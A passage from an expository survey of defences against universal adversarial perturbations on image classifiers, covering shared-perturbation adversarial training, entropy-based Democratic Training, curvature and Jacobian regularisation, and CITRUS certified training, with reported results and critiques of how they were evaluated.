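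Robustness here is the smallest $\ell_\infty$ limit at which a newly computed universal perturbation made the network misclassify 75% of images. For a CIFAR-10 network with 93.3% accuracy, this limit was 14.9 out of 255. Training with groups of 64 raised it to 22.7 with no loss of accuracy, or to 44.1 with accuracy falling to about 90%. Ordinary adversarial training reached limits only about 5 lower at the same accuracy. On 200 ImageNet classes, training with groups of 32 raised the limit from 8.4 to 25.6, while accuracy fell from 77.6% to 72.7%.

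These limits are only upper bounds on robustness, because a better attack might succeed with a smaller perturbation. The search for these limits was also noisy. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a measured limit of 93.3, while another, trained with slightly larger perturbations, had 63.8.

The perturbations that fooled the undefended CIFAR-10 network resembled fine noise. Those that still fooled hardened networks were easy to see and more structured, even object-like, and the largest hid the original picture so completely that a person couldn't have classified it either. Shafahi and colleagues, however, report that perturbations for their hardened AlexNet had little structure. This may be because they limited the perturbation's size to 10, where the attack mostly failed, whereas Mummadi and colleagues let it grow until the attack succeeded.

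An untargeted perturbation sent nearly all images to one dominant class in the undefended ImageNet network, but to a much wider range of classes in the hardened networks. We would expect this under the feature account if training makes the network less sensitive to the faint features of the dominant class. Mummadi and colleagues recommend repeating Jetley and colleagues' experiments on hardened networks to see whether the vulnerable directions are still the ones that the networks use for classification.

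Strengthening protection against one kind of attack can weaken protection against the other. Mummadi and colleagues compared two hardened segmentation networks on street scenes. The networks had similar accuracy on clean images, and both attacks tried to make the network output a chosen scene.

| Training | Limit for a universal attack | Limit for an input-specific attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial | 62.5 | 11 |
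| Shared, groups of 5 | 111.7 | 5.9 |

Their explanation is that an input-specific perturbation can both add features of the target and erase features of the original, for instance by weakening the edges of a windowsill. A universal perturbation is the same for every picture, so it can't erase edges whose positions vary and has to add features instead. Training on shared perturbations therefore teaches a network mostly to resist added features. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that universal perturbations carry features of their own.

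### Democratic Training

Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, repair a finished network without computing any universal perturbations. They start from a measurement inside the network. They use softmax to turn a layer's $d$ activations into probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_d$ and compute the Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{d} p_k \log p_k$$

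Entropy is high when many units are about equally active and low when a few dominate. Four units with activations of 2, 2, 2 and 2 have an entropy of 1.39, the maximum for four units. With activations of 6, 1, 1 and 1, the entropy is 0.12.

In the early layers, images had similar entropies with and without a targeted universal perturbation. In the deepest layers, the perturbed images had clearly lower entropies. The entropy was also low when the network received the perturbation without an image, and the entropies of the perturbed images were close to it. For a ResNet-50, the average entropy was about 7.1 for clean images and 5.6 for perturbed ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that a few features of the perturbation dominate the network's decision. Their method's name refers to the aim of letting more features influence that decision.

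The repair needs clean, labelled images amounting to at most 5% of the training set:

1. Take a batch of clean images and change each one in small steps that lower the entropy of a deep layer, usually the last pooling layer. Keep the change within the size limit.
2. Compute the cross-entropy loss for the changed images, using their correct labels, and for the clean images.
3. Update the weights to lower $\alpha L_{\text{low}} + (1 - \alpha) L_{\text{clean}}$, where $\alpha$ balances robustness against clean accuracy.
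4. Repeat with the updated network.

The method does not require a target class, which saves time when there are a thousand classes. Repairing a network took 19 minutes on average.

Sun and colleagues tested seven networks with eight target classes each. The average targeted success rate fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, and accuracy on perturbed images rose from 12.6% to 69.3%. Clean accuracy fell by about 2 points. However, the attacker had computed these perturbations before the repair. For six of the networks, Sun and colleagues also computed new perturbations with full access to the repaired weights:

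| Network and data | Before repair | Old perturbations, after repair | New perturbations, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 71.4% | 0.2% | 11.5% |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 70.1% | 7.7% | 28.8% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 58.4% | 0.4% | 5.8% |
| MobileNet, sign-language letters | 99.7% | 0.4% | 17.4% |
| ShuffleNetV2, Caltech101 objects | 84.2% | 1.8% | 40.9% |
| ResNet-50, satellite images | 78.4% | 4.8% | 36.9% |

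The new perturbations succeeded 23.6% of the time on average, still far below the original rate. This is the better measure of protection because an attacker who can read the weights would compute a new perturbation. The repair worked less well against untargeted attacks. Old perturbations still changed 30.0% of labels on average, down from 90.7%, and 55.9% on VGG-19, down from 94.3%.

Adversarial training is the obvious alternative. Sun and colleagues report that TRADES, a well-known version, reduced the success rate of targeted attacks to 2.2% but lowered accuracy on clean inputs by 11 percentage points. Fine-tuning on ten precomputed perturbations for a known target, a method much like the 2016 defence, left the attack success rate at 22.3%. The comparison doesn't include universal adversarial training, which would have been the closest competing method.

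Low entropy is a common side effect of universal perturbations, but the attack can succeed without it. Sun and colleagues added a term to the attacker's loss to control entropy. On the unrepaired ResNet-50, this raised the entropy of perturbed images back to 7.07, almost the same as for clean images, and the success rate hardly changed, from 76.4% to 75.9%. Similarly, input-specific attacks did not require low data density, since an informed attacker evaded the density-based detector and still fooled the classifier.

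The repaired ResNet-50 also resisted these normal-entropy perturbations, with attack success rates of at most 0.1%. Sun and colleagues present this as evidence that an attacker who knows the method can't defeat it, but the attacker seems to have computed the perturbations on the original network. A harder test would compute normal-entropy perturbations on the repaired network.

The repair also works against perturbations with normal entropy, so it must do more than make the network handle low entropy. The changed images are a kind of adversarial example, and training on them may make the network less sensitive in many of the directions that a universal perturbation could use. The feature account can explain this, since on that account the repaired network would rely on a wider set of features.

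Whether an image in a low-density region fools a network must depend on how that network behaves there. Adding an old perturbation to an image gives the same pixels, and so the same data density, before and after the network is repaired, yet the success rate falls from 79.4% to 2.8%.

### Penalising curvature

A more direct test of the curvature account would flatten the decision boundary and change nothing else. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) is the closest attempt. It trained networks with a penalty on the curvature of the loss as a function of the input, and they were as robust as adversarially trained networks.

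The penalty makes sense if we approximate the loss near an image by a quadratic, with $H$ now standing for the matrix of its second derivatives:

$$\ell(x + v) \approx \ell(x) + \nabla \ell(x) \cdot v + \tfrac{1}{2} v^\top H v$$

Reversing $v$ changes the sign of the slope term but leaves the curvature term the same. This matters for a universal perturbation, which can't change its sign to suit each image. If the curvature along $v$ is 0.1, a perturbation of length 10 gains 5 from the curvature term with either sign. If a penalty reduces the curvature to 0.01, it gains only 0.5.

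A network that resists every input-specific perturbation of a given size also resists every universal one of that size, because an input-specific attacker can use the same vector for all images. The penalty should therefore help against universal perturbations too.

But the curvature of the loss is different from the curvature of the boundary, which is what the 2017 theorem is about. A linear classifier with two classes shows the difference. Its boundary is perfectly flat, but the second derivatives of its cross-entropy loss are

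$$H = p(1-p)\,ww^\top$$

where $w$ is the difference between the two weight vectors and $p$ is the probability of one class. If $w$ has length 2 and $p = 0.5$, the loss has a curvature of 1 in the direction of $w$. The penalty can reduce this by making $w$ shorter, which changes a slope and leaves the boundary as flat as before. Its success is therefore weaker evidence for curved boundaries than it first appears.

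*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) penalises the slopes of the logits and argues that this also makes the boundary less positively curved, so universal perturbations are less likely to succeed. The argument approximates second derivatives by products of first derivatives. In a linear classifier, the second derivatives of the logits are zero, but these products are not. Smaller slopes also protect a network more directly, because they move the boundary further from the input if the gaps between logits stay the same.

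To test the 2017 theorem, researchers could penalise boundary curvature only in the shared subspace, check that the distance along the normals stayed the same, and compute new universal perturbations. If these were much weaker, that would greatly strengthen the case that curvature helps cause the vulnerability.

### Proofs that no perturbation works

A defence that withstands known attacks may still fail against a stronger one. Certification proves that no perturbation within a given limit can change the classifier's answer, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the defence. One certification method, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the results. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that this also reduces the curvature of the decision boundary.

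Another common method, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel value with the range it could take and computes the resulting range for every unit, layer by layer. If the lowest possible logit for the correct class is above the highest possible logit for every other class, no perturbation within the limit can fool the network on that image. The ranges are often too wide because the method treats the units as independent. For example, if one unit outputs $x$ and another outputs $-x$, with $x$ between −0.1 and 0.1, their sum is always zero, but the method computes a range of −0.2 to 0.2.

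Certifying images one at a time also underestimates robustness to universal perturbations. In the example with three images, the input-specific guarantee covers none of them, even though any single vector leaves at least two correctly classified.

Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, use this difference in a training method called CITRUS. A perturbation that fools only one image is harmless as a universal attack, so they concentrate on perturbations that fool at least two. If such a perturbation fools image $x_i$, it must also fool some other image, so it is enough to look among the perturbations that fool the others. For each batch, the method does the following:

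1. For each image $x_j$, compute an input-specific perturbation $v_j$.
2. Add $v_j$ to every other image $x_i$ in the batch, but not to $x_j$ itself.
3. Put a small box around each $x_i + v_j$ and use interval bounds to find a worst-case loss for the box.
4. Update the weights to lower the sum of these losses.

The boxes cover only part of the dangerous region, so training alone can't guarantee robustness, and the network has to be verified separately afterwards. But leaving out each image's own perturbation makes the training less restrictive. Xu and Singh report clean accuracy up to 10.3% higher than with earlier certified training.

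In the CITRUS paper's comparison with universal adversarial training, the proof covered 35.62% of images for CITRUS and 1.51% for the adversarially trained network. The low second figure means that the verifier could guarantee almost nothing about that network, not that an attacker could fool it on the other 98% of images. The network may well resist every known attack. Even CITRUS's guaranteed accuracy is far below the 91.8% that Shafahi and colleagues measured under attack on CIFAR-10, though the two figures may come from different networks or limits on perturbation size.

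The proof doesn't depend on why universal perturbations exist, so it doesn't help choose between the explanations based on curvature, features and density. The training method is slightly more informative. If the sensitive directions of different images were unrelated, a perturbation made for one image would act on the others much like random noise, and training on it would do little to protect them.
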